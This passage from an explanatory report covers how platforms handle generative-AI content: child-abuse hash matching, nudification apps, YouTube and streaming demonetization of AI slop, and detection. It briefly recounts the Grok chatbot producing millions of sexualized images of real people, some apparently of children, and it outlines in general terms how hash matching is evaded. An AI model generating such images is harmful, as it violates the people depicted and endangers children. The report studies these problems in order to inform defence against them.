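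A direct test would show one group of toddlers AI clips and another group ordinary short cartoons, then compare what they learned or how well they concentrated afterwards. Without the second group, a study could not separate the effect of AI from that of fast, fragmentary video in general, which children were watching long before 2022. Such a test is less urgent for violent videos or a cartoon about drinking bleach, because few parents would want to wait for the results before keeping these away from a two-year-old.

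### Choosing what to let in

YouTube Kids could avoid having to find bad videos by admitting only channels that someone has checked. YouTube moved in this direction in 2019, when Wojcicki announced that it had raised its standards for the app and "drastically" reduced the number of channels. Someone who generates videos with AI would still need this approval. But approval becomes less reliable if an approved channel starts using AI and publishes ten times as much, unless YouTube also checks the new videos.

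It is unclear how strictly YouTube applies this. YouTube said that none of the 15 channels named in the *New York Times* article were on YouTube Kids, but Lajka reported that AI videos were easy to find there. Outsiders cannot easily check. Papadamou and colleagues had to study the main site because YouTube gave researchers no way to collect videos from the app. In April 2026 YouTube confirmed that it was developing AI labels for YouTube Kids but gave no date, and it does not appear to have announced their launch by early December.

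Stricter rules on what gets into the app don't protect children who watch the main site. One Texas mother told Lajka that she used to play nursery rhymes for her two-year-old on her own YouTube account while she cooked dinner. The girl soon learned to scroll through the short videos, and her mother removed YouTube from the iPad after finding several disturbing ones in the viewing history.

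## Image fingerprints and newly generated sexual abuse images

Sexual abuse images of children leave less room for dispute than disturbing cartoons, because the law defines them and trained analysts apply the definition. Once analysts have confirmed that a file is illegal, any platform can find copies of it through *hash matching*, without anyone reviewing the image again. The platform computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of each uploaded file and compares it with a shared list of fingerprints of known abuse images. Abusers can now use generative AI to produce new images whose fingerprints are not on the list.

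### How the matching works

*Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, distinguishes two kinds of hash. One kind, the cryptographic hash, identifies only exact copies. Changing a single pixel gives a file a completely different hash, according to *Our Methodology and Data Standards* by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit that finds abuse images and gets them removed. An abuser could therefore evade exact matching by saving a picture at a different size.

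A perceptual hash is a fingerprint of a picture that changes only a little when the picture changes a little. The best-known example is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid began developing in 2009. It originally turned a picture black and white, divided it into squares and recorded the shading of each. Resizing the picture leaves that pattern almost unchanged. The software reports a match if the distance between two fingerprints falls below a threshold.

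Suppose a fingerprint consists of 64 ones and zeros. A resized copy might differ from the original in three places, and an unrelated photograph in about 32. A system that counted up to eight differences as a match would easily separate the two. Raising that limit to 20 would catch copies that had been edited more heavily, but also some innocent photographs that happen to have light and dark areas in the same places.

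Ofcom points out that hash matching compares pictures rather than the things they show. It can match similar-looking pictures of different objects, but it does not match two very different pictures of the same object. Anyone who could easily replace a picture with a different-looking one could therefore get past it.

### Why a list suited the problem

For decades, few abusers could easily replace a known image with a new one. Taking a new photograph meant committing another crime against a child and risking prison again, but they could copy an old one in seconds, so the same files circulated for years. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives the reports that American companies must file, has tracked one child's images for 20 years. They have appeared more than 1.4 million times in the files sent to it.

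NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*, and those from companies contained 61.8 million files. These included 29.4 million images, of which 13.9 million were unique, and 26.3 million videos, of which 7.3 million were unique. More than half of the images and nearly three-quarters of the videos were therefore repeats. These shares probably overstate how much of the circulating material is old, because companies rely heavily on hash matching, which detects only what is already on a list.

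NCMEC's analysts review a file at least three times before they add its hash to the organization's list. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. It also sent platforms more than 172,000 removal notices, and the platforms took an average of 2.6 days to remove the images and videos. The IWF added 317,101 images and videos to its own list in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

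Low participation is the main weakness in this record. Companies choose whether to use NCMEC's list, and only 78 do, while at least 2,000 have registered to file reports. Five companies supplied over 75% of the reports in 2025.

Hash matching also requires that the platform be able to see the file. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), which covers messaging and similar services, Meta identified 3.6 million abuse files involving EU users in 2023 and 1.5 million in 2024. Part of the fall may be due to Meta's decision to encrypt Messenger conversations by default from December 2023, which prevents it from reading what people send. If so, encryption reduced the reach of hash matching more than generative AI did in those years.

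### A new image is on no list

Even before generative AI, hash matching could not detect new abuse photographs of real children, because it only finds images already on a list. Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, told the Commission that in 2023 it suspended two EU accounts for sharing known abuse images and 938 for sharing new ones. Yubo is a small service and may be unusual, but its figures show that hash matching is of little use where most of the material is new.

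Generative AI widens the gap because it makes new images easy to produce. By the scarce-resource test, hash matching should fail against these images, and it does miss each one the first time someone uploads it.

Once an AI-generated abuse image is on a hash list, copies of it are as easy to catch as copies of any photograph. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* explains that British law treats such an image as a photograph if it is indistinguishable from one, and that the IWF adds these images to the same hash list as photographs. Hash matching can therefore stop an AI-generated image that thousands of people share, but not one that its maker keeps private or replaces with a new one each time.

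A person must also look at every new image before it can go on the list. The IWF has 14 assessors for this work.

### How many confirmed images there are

The flood of new images that Kelley and colleagues' child-safety specialists expected did not reach the IWF in 2025. It confirmed 449,298 images of child sexual abuse that year and identified 4,586 of them, or 1%, as AI-generated. In the first half of 2026 it confirmed 6,310 AI-generated images, as reported by Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. The 40% in the headline compares six months with a whole year. Month for month, the IWF was finding almost three times as many as in 2025. (Pandey gives the 2025 total as 4,512, a small discrepancy that makes no difference to the trend.)

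That comparison starts from a low point, however. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) counts 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. Videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025, according to IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels*. If these figures all count the same kind of material, the IWF must have found about 7,000 still images in 2024 and roughly a third fewer in 2025. Part of the jump in 2026 is therefore a recovery from that fall, although 6,310 in six months is also well above the 2024 rate.

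These numbers cover only what the IWF found and confirmed, and its 17 analysts can search only part of the internet. The analysts also find AI-generated images harder to recognize. They used to look for an overly polished finish, but in 2025 they reported that this no longer worked because many AI-generated images now look like ordinary photographs. If an analyst mistakes one for a photograph, the IWF's statistics will be slightly wrong, but the image still goes on the list and platforms can block it. The mistake matters much more to the police, who may spend time searching for a child who does not exist.

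### A million reports that were not AI-generated images

NCMEC's figures for AI are far larger, and for months people misread them. Its reporting form had a single box marked "Generative AI", which companies ticked for many reasons. In July 2025 the *New York Times* ran a story with a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet. It reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. Amazon had filed 380,000 of the 485,000 reports.

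Amazon later told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated images, according to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. The company had been scanning data collected to train AI models and had reported files that seemed to match known abuse images. So at least 78% of the "flood" did not involve AI-generated images. A press release for a Senate bill had already cited the article as evidence.

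Most of the files did not show abuse. Amazon (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in a letter that it had reported 1,098,047 items in 2025 and that human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 of them, and Amazon retracted the other 99.6%.

NCMEC's annual report counted 1.5 million reports with some connection to AI in 2025. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* now puts the number at more than 400,000 and breaks it down.

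| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Abuse images that companies found in training data | 12,000+ |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse images | 7,000+ |
| Users attempting to generate them with written prompts | 30,000+ |
| Users putting an abuse file into an AI tool without a written prompt | 145,000+ |
| Other exploitation, such as through chatbots | 3,000+ |
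| Some connection with AI, but too little detail to classify | 200,000+ |

Fewer than 2% of the reports definitely concern someone who had generated or possessed such images. The annual report counts 182,000 reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" them, which is the sum of the second, third and fourth rows. About four-fifths of that total comes from the fourth row.

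In a separate count of confirmed images and videos, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025, while the companies that submitted files had marked only about 11,000. Even if NCMEC had found all 158,000 in 2025, they would have made up about 1% of the 14.6 million files of all kinds it labelled that year. This is close to the IWF's share for 2025, and the two organizations work largely from different sources.

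In January 2026 Pfefferkorn called it "really good news" that there were so few reports of AI-generated images. NCMEC's later breakdown makes her comment seem a little too reassuring, because NCMEC cannot classify half of the reports, and tens of thousands of others are about people trying to make such images. But she was right that the number given to the public was greatly inflated.

### Classifiers for images nobody has seen

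Platforms can also train a classifier to estimate whether a picture shows abuse, even if the picture is on no list. The classifier does not need to know whether a person or a machine made the picture, at least in countries where both are illegal. (The IWF notes that some EU members have not yet outlawed AI-generated abuse images.)

Classifiers make more mistakes than hash matching. According to the Commission, human reviewers rejected 10 (0.54%) of the 1,834 files that Google's hash matching flagged in the EU in 2024. Yubo, which uses classifiers to detect new abuse images and adults grooming children, reported an error rate of 13%, down from 20% the year before. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because Yubo's covers both images and conversations and counts a case as an error whenever moderators took no action. Neither rate includes the abuse that the software missed.

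Error rates also depend on how a company sets its tools. The Commission mentions a false positive rate as low as 1 in 50 billion for some tools, yet almost all of Amazon's matches were wrong. In The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), a spokesperson said Amazon had deliberately set a loose threshold to avoid missing anything. Amazon also scanned billions of files, nearly all of them harmless. Even if the total was only two billion, it wrongly flagged about one harmless file in 1,800. When real abuse images are that rare, almost all the files a tool flags can be harmless even if it misclassifies very few of the files it scans.

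A classifier on a busy platform can flag far more harmless photographs than abusive ones. Suppose people upload 10 million photographs a day, of which 100 show abuse, and the classifier catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging one harmless photograph in 1,000. Reviewers would receive 90 abuse images a day mixed in with about 10,000 harmless ones, including many family beach pictures. The platform could set a stricter threshold and miss more abuse, or hire more people to look through users' photographs. Cheaper image generation makes this choice harder for the platform at no expense to the abuser.

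Smaller companies can at least get the software for free. Discord, a chat service, built a classifier that detects both known and unknown abuse images and released it as open source. The Commission reports "positive results" for the classifier but gives no error rate.

### What AI developers promised

Developers can also try to keep their own models from producing abuse images. In April 2024 Amazon joined a set of voluntary commitments organized by Thorn, a child-safety organization, and the non-profit All Tech Is Human. The commitments cover a model's development, release and maintenance.

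One step is to remove illegal images from training data. Hash matching suits this well because many of the files are old and already listed. Removing them also spares victims from having pictures of their abuse built into a commercial product. But a model trained on clean data may still generate such images, so developers also screen requests and results. Amazon reports that it blocks exploitative prompts and responses, puts an invisible watermark on the pictures its own models make, and knows of no case in which those models generated child abuse images. This is Amazon's account of its own products, and it can cover only what Amazon detected.

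Outsiders have trouble checking such claims because a tester who got a model to produce abuse material would have created an illegal image. In *Your generative AI product is evolving fast*, Potapov advises companies to test their safeguards without asking for abuse material and to involve lawyers first. Potapov works for the Tech Coalition, an alliance of more than 60 technology companies. The British government plans to let designated bodies test whether models can produce such material, but according to the IWF, no law requires companies to test a model before releasing it or to publish the results.

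Such commitments also bind only the companies that sign them. Potapov describes people who alter a customizable model and sell it as a tool for generating abuse images, where the original developer can't see it.

### From the image to the tool

"Nudification" apps turn an ordinary photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. They have made sexual deepfakes of adults and children easy to produce, and NCMEC is tracking cases across the United States in which the culprit was a classmate of the victim. Deleting one of these pictures from a platform doesn't stop the app from making another, so prosecutors, companies and legislators have targeted the apps themselves. This approach aims to limit access to the apps, which depends on scarce resources their operators need to reach customers, such as a place in an app store, advertising, web hosting or a recognizable name.

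Some of these are easy to replace. In June 2025 Meta sued a Hong Kong company that had repeatedly got ads for nudification apps past Meta's reviewers. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, found 55 such apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, although both stores prohibited them. Apple and Google removed many of the apps after hearing about them, much as YouTube acted on the channels a reporter sent it.

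Lawsuits have closed some websites. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification sites, which together had attracted over 200 million visits in six months. By June 2025, ten were offline or no longer available in California. Those unavailable in California may have blocked users there and kept operating elsewhere.

MrDeepFakes, the largest site for sharing sexual deepfakes, closed in May 2025 after a company stopped providing it with an essential service. Its operators said they would not reopen it. The attack-for-hire sites that came back after police seizures had lost only their web addresses, but MrDeepFakes reported losing data as well. It also had a large community, which is harder to replace than an address.

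It is much less clear whether the trade as a whole has shrunk. Graphika, a company that studies online networks, counted 24 million visitors to 34 providers of these images in September 2023. In 2025 the publication Indicator estimated that 85 nudification sites had an average of 18.5 million visitors a month. The difference may not reflect a real decline, because the two counts cover different sites and used different methods, and neither includes people who had moved to phone apps or general-purpose chatbots. Measuring displacement would require following the same users, or at least the whole market, before and after a closure.

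The Grok episode showed how quickly the activity could appear somewhere new. Around the start of January 2026, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to sexualize photographs of real people, and Grok posted the results publicly. Users did not need to find a specialist site or install an app. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 pictures that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Its definition of "sexualized" included people in swimwear, so most of the images would not count as nudes, and many may not have been illegal.

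X first restricted image generation on the network to paying subscribers, then announced that it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. X could make this change for everyone at once because Grok ran on its owner's computers. But X introduced the restriction only after an international outcry, and reporters found that Grok still produced some such images once it was in place.

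### Laws against the tools

Britain has made it a crime to adapt an AI model to create child abuse images or to distribute such a model, and Pandey reports a maximum sentence of five years for developing one. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) notes that Parliament has also decided to criminalize making or supplying AI tools that can create intimate images more generally. In the European Union, an amendment to the AI Act has banned nudification apps and AI-generated child abuse material since 2 December 2026. The ban is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

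These laws don't depend on recognizing an image, so they can also apply to tools that use future technology. They should work best against businesses that need to advertise openly, take payments and stay in an app store, because a company that sells a tool for undressing people has to tell its customers what the tool does. They are less effective against a free model that someone runs at home, or a seller in a country that ignores foreign courts. A general photo editor with poor safeguards is also a harder case for prosecutors than an app that advertises fake nudes.

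### Fingerprints for deepfakes

Legislators also still regulate the images themselves. The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. In practice, platforms need hash matching, or something very similar, to find identical copies.

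Britain has gone further by expecting platforms to block listed images before they spread. Ofcom (2026) gave platforms until 30 September to introduce hash matching for intimate images, including explicit deepfakes, or prove that they had something equally effective. Companies that fail in their duties risk fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. Ofcom recommends the list run by StopNCII.org, which lets people create a fingerprint of an intimate picture on their own device without uploading the picture.

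Children in Britain have a similar service called Report Remove, which also gives a rough indication of demand. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports from children who believed that somebody had faked or manipulated a sexual image of them, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Ordinary editing software may have produced some of these images, and reports may have risen partly because more children heard about the service. But the reports come from the victims, so unlike most figures on this subject, they do not depend on what a platform detects.

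Fingerprints can help these children a lot, because much of the harm comes from a picture spreading through a school, and a platform that has the fingerprint can block the same file from being uploaded again. But someone must have the file to fingerprint it. A girl who hears that a fake of her is circulating in a group chat must first get a copy, and if the boy who made it generates another, she needs a copy of that one too.

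## AI slop and the rules on who gets paid

Most of what people make with image, video and music generators is legal, so a list of forbidden files can't stop it. The worst of it is commonly called *slop*, meaning low-quality content that people mass-produce with generative AI, usually to collect views or payments. Email spammers needed a bank willing to handle their sales, but slop producers often get their money from the platform that hosts them, which can stop paying without anyone else's help.

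### How slop earns money

YouTube shares advertising revenue with channels that have built an audience. Since 2023 a channel has needed 1,000 subscribers, plus either 4,000 hours of viewing in a year or 10 million views in 90 days on Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos. Creators get 55% of the advertising revenue on longer videos. On Shorts, YouTube pools the revenue, divides it according to views, and pays creators 45% of their allocation. Facebook has paid bonuses to invited creators whose posts drew many reactions, and TikTok pays for views of videos longer than a minute. Music services mostly put subscribers' fees into a pool and divide it according to each track's share of plays.

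None of these schemes requires loyal fans, because platforms now recommend posts to people who don't follow the account. Someone who publishes 50 pictures a day needs only one to catch on.

In an early study of AI slop, *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth* (2024), Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein examined more than 100 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. One image drew 40 million views. Facebook was recommending such images to people who did not follow the pages, and some commenters evidently thought the images were real. Some pages sent readers to outside websites full of ads, while others tried to sell products that did not exist. The study shows that the method worked, but it doesn't measure how common the method was, because the pages were chosen for posting AI images.

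The best-known figures for YouTube come from Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing tools, including AI ones. In late 2025 it went through the 100 leading channels in each country, about 15,000 in all, and identified 278 that published only AI-generated material. Together, those channels had about 63 billion views. Kapwing also opened a new YouTube account and found that slop made up just over 20% of the first 500 Shorts that appeared.

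The second figure comes from one run on one account with no viewing history, in the part of the site where clips are shortest and cheapest to make. It doesn't show that a fifth of YouTube is slop, though people often repeat it as if it did. The 278 channels were under 2% of those surveyed. Kapwing stands to gain from the publicity, but its method is simple enough for anyone to repeat, whereas YouTube's own announcements can't be checked that way. Kapwing's revenue estimates are weaker because they rely on public view counts and assumed advertising rates. It put the top earner at about $4.25 million a year. Fairplay's campaign about children's videos used the same number, so Fairplay's figure probably refers to a single channel.

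### What YouTube stopped paying for

On 15 July 2025, YouTube first renamed its rule against earning money from "repetitious content" as a rule against "inauthentic content". YouTube called this a "minor update" to make clear that the rule covered mass-produced videos, which had never been eligible. AdTech Today's *YouTube Updates Monetization Policy to Address Inauthentic Content* mentions large numbers of near-identical videos, and slideshows with nearly the same narration. Channels that used AI could still earn money.

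In January 2026 YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, promised to build on systems that had been "very successful in combatting spam and clickbait" (Tubefilter, 2026). He also warned against deciding too early what counts as rubbish, since watching strangers play video games had once seemed odd too. That month YouTube closed 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views, according to *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026). Those views are equal to about 7% of the total Kapwing had counted.

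In July 2026 YouTube renamed the rule again, to "generic or repetitive content", and listed three types of video that cannot earn money. A spokesperson told Tubefilter that "this is not a new policy" and that the company wanted to give creators more useful feedback when they broke the rule.

The new name may matter more than YouTube suggested. Software can measure repetition by comparing a channel's videos with one another. A check for repetition relied on the work it took people to vary 200 scripts, but a language model can vary that many in minutes. By the scarce-resource test, a rule against repetition alone should therefore weaken. "Generic" could also cover 200 videos that all differ but have no substance, though somebody would then have to judge whether a video has any.

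The penalty relies on a channel that already qualifies for payment being harder to replace than a video. Recommendations make replacing one easier than it looks. If 100,000 strangers each watch three minutes of one video, that adds up to 5,000 hours, more than the year's requirement. The producer still needs 1,000 subscribers and has to pass YouTube's review.

In the latest change, YouTube announced on 4 December 2026 that fully AI-generated music tracks would get nothing from subscription payouts (Flynn, 2026, *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music*). It explained that subscribers' money "should benefit the people who make the music" (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music*). The tracks can still earn from advertising if they meet the other rules (Stereogum, 2026, *YouTube Demonetizes AI Music*), so the headlines about YouTube demonetizing AI music went too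 far.

Creative Bloq's *If Apple and Spotify are cracking down on AI slop*, an opinion piece published before the December decision, offers one explanation for the gap. On a subscription service, every play of a slop track takes money from other musicians, who complain. YouTube earns most of its money from advertising, so it has less reason to act. The decision fits that argument fairly well, since YouTube protected the pool that record companies care about and made no change to advertising. But the argument does not fit Shorts, where creators also share a pool of money, so a slop video reduces everyone else's share.

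### Songs that nobody plays

Music services publish better figures than video platforms. Deezer, a French streaming service, received about 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in spring 2026, roughly 44% of its daily uploads, according to The Fader (2026). Belfiore (2026) reported in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés* that in July the share passed half for the first time. By October, Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 such tracks a day.

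Few people listen to fully AI-generated tracks on Deezer. Deezer's Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, puts them at 1–3% of plays and says that up to 85% of their plays in 2025 were fraudulent. If that rate still held, plays of AI music by real people could make up as little as 0.15–0.45% of all plays on Deezer. Deezer licenses its detection software to other companies, so it benefits from alarm about AI uploads, but these figures suggest a small audience.

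Fraud is profitable because royalties come from a common pool, so an account can generate more in royalties than its subscription costs. If a subscription costs $11 a month and a play counts after half a minute, a program that plays music around the clock can register about 84,000 plays in a month. At 0.3 cents each, those plays earn about $250, which comes out of other musicians' royalties.

If a fraudster's bots play one unknown song 84,000 times, it looks suspicious, but the same plays spread over 10,000 songs come to only about eight each. The supply of songs used to limit this kind of fraud, because recording 10,000 of them wasn't feasible. A music generator can produce that many in days. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a North Carolina musician, Michael Smith, with taking more than $10 million in royalties this way, using bots and hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs.

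Some payment rules make this harder regardless of who or what wrote the song. Deezer excludes manipulated plays of any kind from royalties. Spotify pays nothing for a track with fewer than 1,000 plays in a year, and has presented this as a defence against paying for AI tracks, Flynn reports. The account in the example makes about a million plays a year, so it could get at most about 1,000 songs to that threshold, and each would be easier to notice. The threshold also takes money from honest musicians with very small audiences. A more thorough change would be to pay each subscriber's fee only to the artists that subscriber played, as SoundCloud has done for some musicians since 2021. The $11 account could then never return more than $11, however many songs the fraudster had, although stolen accounts would still be worth using.

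Services differ in what they do with AI music that breaks no other rule.

| Service | Can listeners find fully AI-generated tracks? | Can the tracks earn royalties? |
|---|---|---|
| Bandcamp, Qobuz | No | No |
| Tidal | Not from 9 December 2026 | Not since July 2026 |
| Deezer | Yes, but Deezer does not recommend them | Yes, except from fraudulent plays |
| Spotify | Yes, with limits on recommendation | Yes, above 1,000 plays a year |
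| YouTube | Yes, but it recommends low-quality ones less | From advertising only |

Spotify's removal figures are hard to interpret. The company reports removing over 50 million slop and spam tracks from its recommendations in a year and deleting another 75 million, according to McNeal (2026) in *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions*. It had already announced the 75 million in September 2025. Both totals include spam unrelated to AI, such as duplicates and tracks cut artificially short, and neither measures how much spam Spotify missed. The motive for the spam is clearer, since Spotify's payouts to the music business grew from $1 billion in 2014 to $10 billion in 2024, according to the company's *FIGHTING IMPERSONATION, SPAM, AND DECEPTION*.

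### Tidal tries payment first, then a ban

Tidal, a small service popular with audiophiles, is the closest thing to a test. From 15 July 2026 it put a badge on wholly AI-generated tracks and stopped paying royalties on them, as The Next Web's *TIDAL will strip royalties from AI-generated music and tag every track* (2026) described. It also blocked direct sales of these tracks to fans. 404 Media reported that Tidal did not intend at that stage to remove AI music entirely.

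Four months later, Tidal banned AI music. *Tidal Bans AI Music, Moves to Delete 29 Million Slop Songs* (Landymore, 2026) reports that over 43% of the tracks submitted in the previous 90 days were fully AI-generated. The royalties had ended before those 90 days began. Tidal was receiving up to 85,000 such tracks a day, close to Deezer's number.

So cutting payment did not noticeably reduce the supply, but this is weak evidence against payment rules in general. Musicians usually upload through a distributor, which sends the same track to many services at once. Uploaders save nothing by leaving Tidal out, and Spotify and YouTube were still paying. A fair test would require the largest services to stop paying at about the same time.

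The ban will save musicians little money. Tidal says that 96% of AI-generated songs get no plays, so those songs take nothing from the royalty pool. The rest had already lost their royalties in July. The benefits of the ban are search results that are easier to use and fewer fakes of real artists.

### Looking for signs of AI

Tidal's ban works only if Tidal can identify AI-generated songs, and it can't rely on listeners to do this. In a 2025 survey that Deezer commissioned from the polling company Ipsos, 97% of people failed a blind test with two AI songs and one human one. If passing meant labelling all three correctly, they did worse than chance, since one in eight people guessing at random would pass. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) describes a later survey in which 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists. Deezer's data show that 57%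 had some. This is compatible with AI's tiny share of plays, because a single AI-generated song in a playlist of 300 is enough for a user to be included in the 57%.

Software does better for now. Deezer's detector recognizes music from the most widely used generators, including Suno and Udio, and the company can add others if it has examples of their output. The detector is a surface-feature fix, and it does not generalize if each new generator requires new training. Deezer reports progress towards detecting music from generators it has no examples of. This could be tested by freezing the detector and trying it on a generator released a year later.

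Other companies rely on disclosure. Apple Music asks record labels and distributors to declare AI-generated music, and Spotify lets artists add AI credits. Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube will now automatically detect and label AI videos* quotes Spotify acknowledging that a missing credit does not rule out AI, because the credits depend on disclosure. Disclosure will therefore reveal AI use by honest musicians but not by someone running 10,000 fake songs.

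YouTube now labels some videos whether or not the creator discloses anything. RouteNote, a music distributor, says a video gets a permanent label if it was made with YouTube's own AI tools or carries C2PA metadata, a standard record of how a file was made, that identifies it as fully AI-generated. YouTube also uses undisclosed "internal signals". Metadata is good evidence when present, but re-recording a video or saving it in another program can remove it. A watermark, which the generator hides in the picture or sound, is harder to remove, but it requires the generator's maker to cooperate, and people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can switch it off.

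Spotify has also started looking at who is behind a profile. It told Fortune (2026) that artists use AI in many ways, but that it can help determine whether a profile represents an actual human. The year before, an invented band called the Velvet Sundown, whose members appeared in AI-generated photographs, had attracted a large audience. A check on whether an artist exists should outlast a check on how a song sounds, because a better music generator doesn't make an invented artist real. But it won't catch a real person who uploads slop under his own name.

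Labels are still the usual response. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of 40 popular social media platforms, collected between April and June 2025. Just over two-thirds had explicit rules on AI-generated content, mostly extending existing bans to it or requiring disclosure. Fewer had rules on payment, and those that did tended to be sites for creative work or sharing knowledge. YouTube's rule changes came after the data was collected. The paper also cites research finding that labels sometimes raise trust and engagement and sometimes lower them. Labels also don't stop producers of dull videos from getting paid.

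### People who lose income by mistake

Wrongly labeling a song as AI-generated insults the musician, but wrongly deleting it does more harm because it ends their income from that song. If, hypothetically, one in 100 of the 29 million tracks on Tidal's list were made by people, the purge would wrongly delete 290,000 songs.

Payment rules that ignore authorship also harm honest creators. Many YouTube creators narrate over maps, drawings or old film without appearing on camera, and some have done so for years. Constantin reports complaints that YouTube's crackdown is penalizing such creators even when they make everything themselves, and that its recommendations now favour hosts who show their faces. Slop channels do often lack a presenter, but this is a poor way to identify them because a video generator can easily add one. If YouTube does favour faces, honest creators who are uncomfortable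 on camera will find it harder to adapt than slop producers will.

Nobody outside YouTube knows how many creators this has affected. The complaints come from people who noticed a fall in views and inferred the cause, but views fall for many reasons. *YouTube Reportedly Planning To Demonetize AI-Generated Music* (Kotzer, 2026) links to a clearer case, involving a man with ALS, a disease that can take away speech. He speaks with an AI-generated voice, and YouTube took away his channel's income, then apologized and restored it. Detecting synthetic speech does not show whether a real person is using it to speak.

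YouTube has also surveyed viewers, asking them to rate videos for slop on a five-point scale. This measures what people dislike more directly than a detector does. But viewers may still confuse whether a machine made a video with whether it is bad, and creators worry about the survey's accuracy. Some also suspect that Google will use the answers to train its own video generators.

### The case for judging the output

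YouTube argues that using AI is not harmful in itself. Its head of recorded-music business development, Waleed Diab, told Flynn that YouTube prefers "to provide guardrails while allowing potentially new things to grow". He said a musician who uses AI as an aid should still earn money and appear in recommendations. Tidal accepts part of this argument. Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties* reports that Tidal acknowledged a debate over whether music from properly licensed AI models should earn royalties.

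YouTube also has a commercial reason to take this view. Its parent company, Google, makes the music generator Lyria and the video generator Veo. eWeek's *YouTube CEO Says Cutting ‘AI Slop’ Is a 2026 Priority* (2026) reports that more than a million channels used YouTube's AI creation tools every day in December 2025. YouTube will not want a definition of slop that covers most of what those tools produce. But it can identify output from its own tools more reliably than output from other companies' tools, and its permanent labels make use of that advantage.

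The argument is sound despite the conflict of interest. A rule against AI would have kept the man with ALS from earning, and it would have let through the old content farms and their human writers. But the argument is weak in practice. Deciding what is "repetitive", "generic" or "low quality" takes judgement, and YouTube has to do it across millions of channels, so it will be tempted to rely on signs that software can measure. Its music rule already does something like this, since "fully AI" depends entirely on how the track was made. A producer might avoid the rule by adding one human guitar part or singing a chorus. Hutchinson expects questions about where YouTube will draw the line.

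### Did cutting the payments work?

YouTube has announced rules and closed channels, but it has not reported how much slop people watched before and after these changes, or how much money it withheld. The 16 closed channels will get no more views, but other channels may pick up their viewers.

The order of events is known in one case, that of fake film trailers. In 2025 YouTube suspended advertising payments to channels that made AI-assisted trailers for films that did not exist or had not come out. According to the trade publication Deadline, two of the largest got their payments back after adding words such as "fan trailer" to their titles. The words later disappeared, and YouTube closed both channels in December 2025. Losing income changed what the producers did, but only while YouTube was checking. Two channels are too few to show a trend, and these two had large audiences to lose.

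The new music rule allows a better test of whether producers respond to money, because it cuts one kind of payment and leaves another. If they do, fully AI-generated tracks' share of plays should fall faster among paying subscribers than among people who listen with advertisements, particularly if the subscriber plays came from bots. If both shares fall equally, something else is probably responsible, such as weaker recommendations. YouTube has the data for this comparison. Outsiders could repeat Kapwing's experiment every few months with many new accounts in several countries, and count views as well as videos. They would also need to follow producers across platforms, since someone who loses a YouTube channel may take the same clips to TikTok.

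Some slop would survive even a perfect payment rule. In August 2026, *AI “news” channels are flooding YouTube with blue-state doom* (Stan, 2026) described AI-generated news channels that invented stories of economic collapse in American states run by Democrats. The videos claimed that shops were running out of food, teachers were resigning in large numbers, and companies were fleeing California. Some drew hundreds of thousands of views. One channel said Walmart was closing hundreds of shops in California, a claim CNN had checked and found false.

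If these channels want advertising money, YouTube can treat them like any other mass-produced content. But someone who wants to influence an election will pay to reach voters and does not need a share of the advertising revenue. The Facebook pages selling products that did not exist did not depend on payments from Facebook either. They made their money from people who believed the pictures, so a platform's recommendations helped them even when the platform paid them nothing.

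## Open submission queues that relied on effort

Magazines, self-publishing services, research archives and software projects often take submissions from anyone. For years many of them had no specific defense against mass-produced submissions. Writing a story or a plausible report of a software flaw took days, and few people would spend that long on something that would probably be rejected. The effort acted as a filter that nobody had designed, and it stopped working when language models could produce a plausible submission in minutes. The people who run the queues have since had to require something else that is hard to supply, or reduce the reward for a successful submission.

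### Clarkesworld

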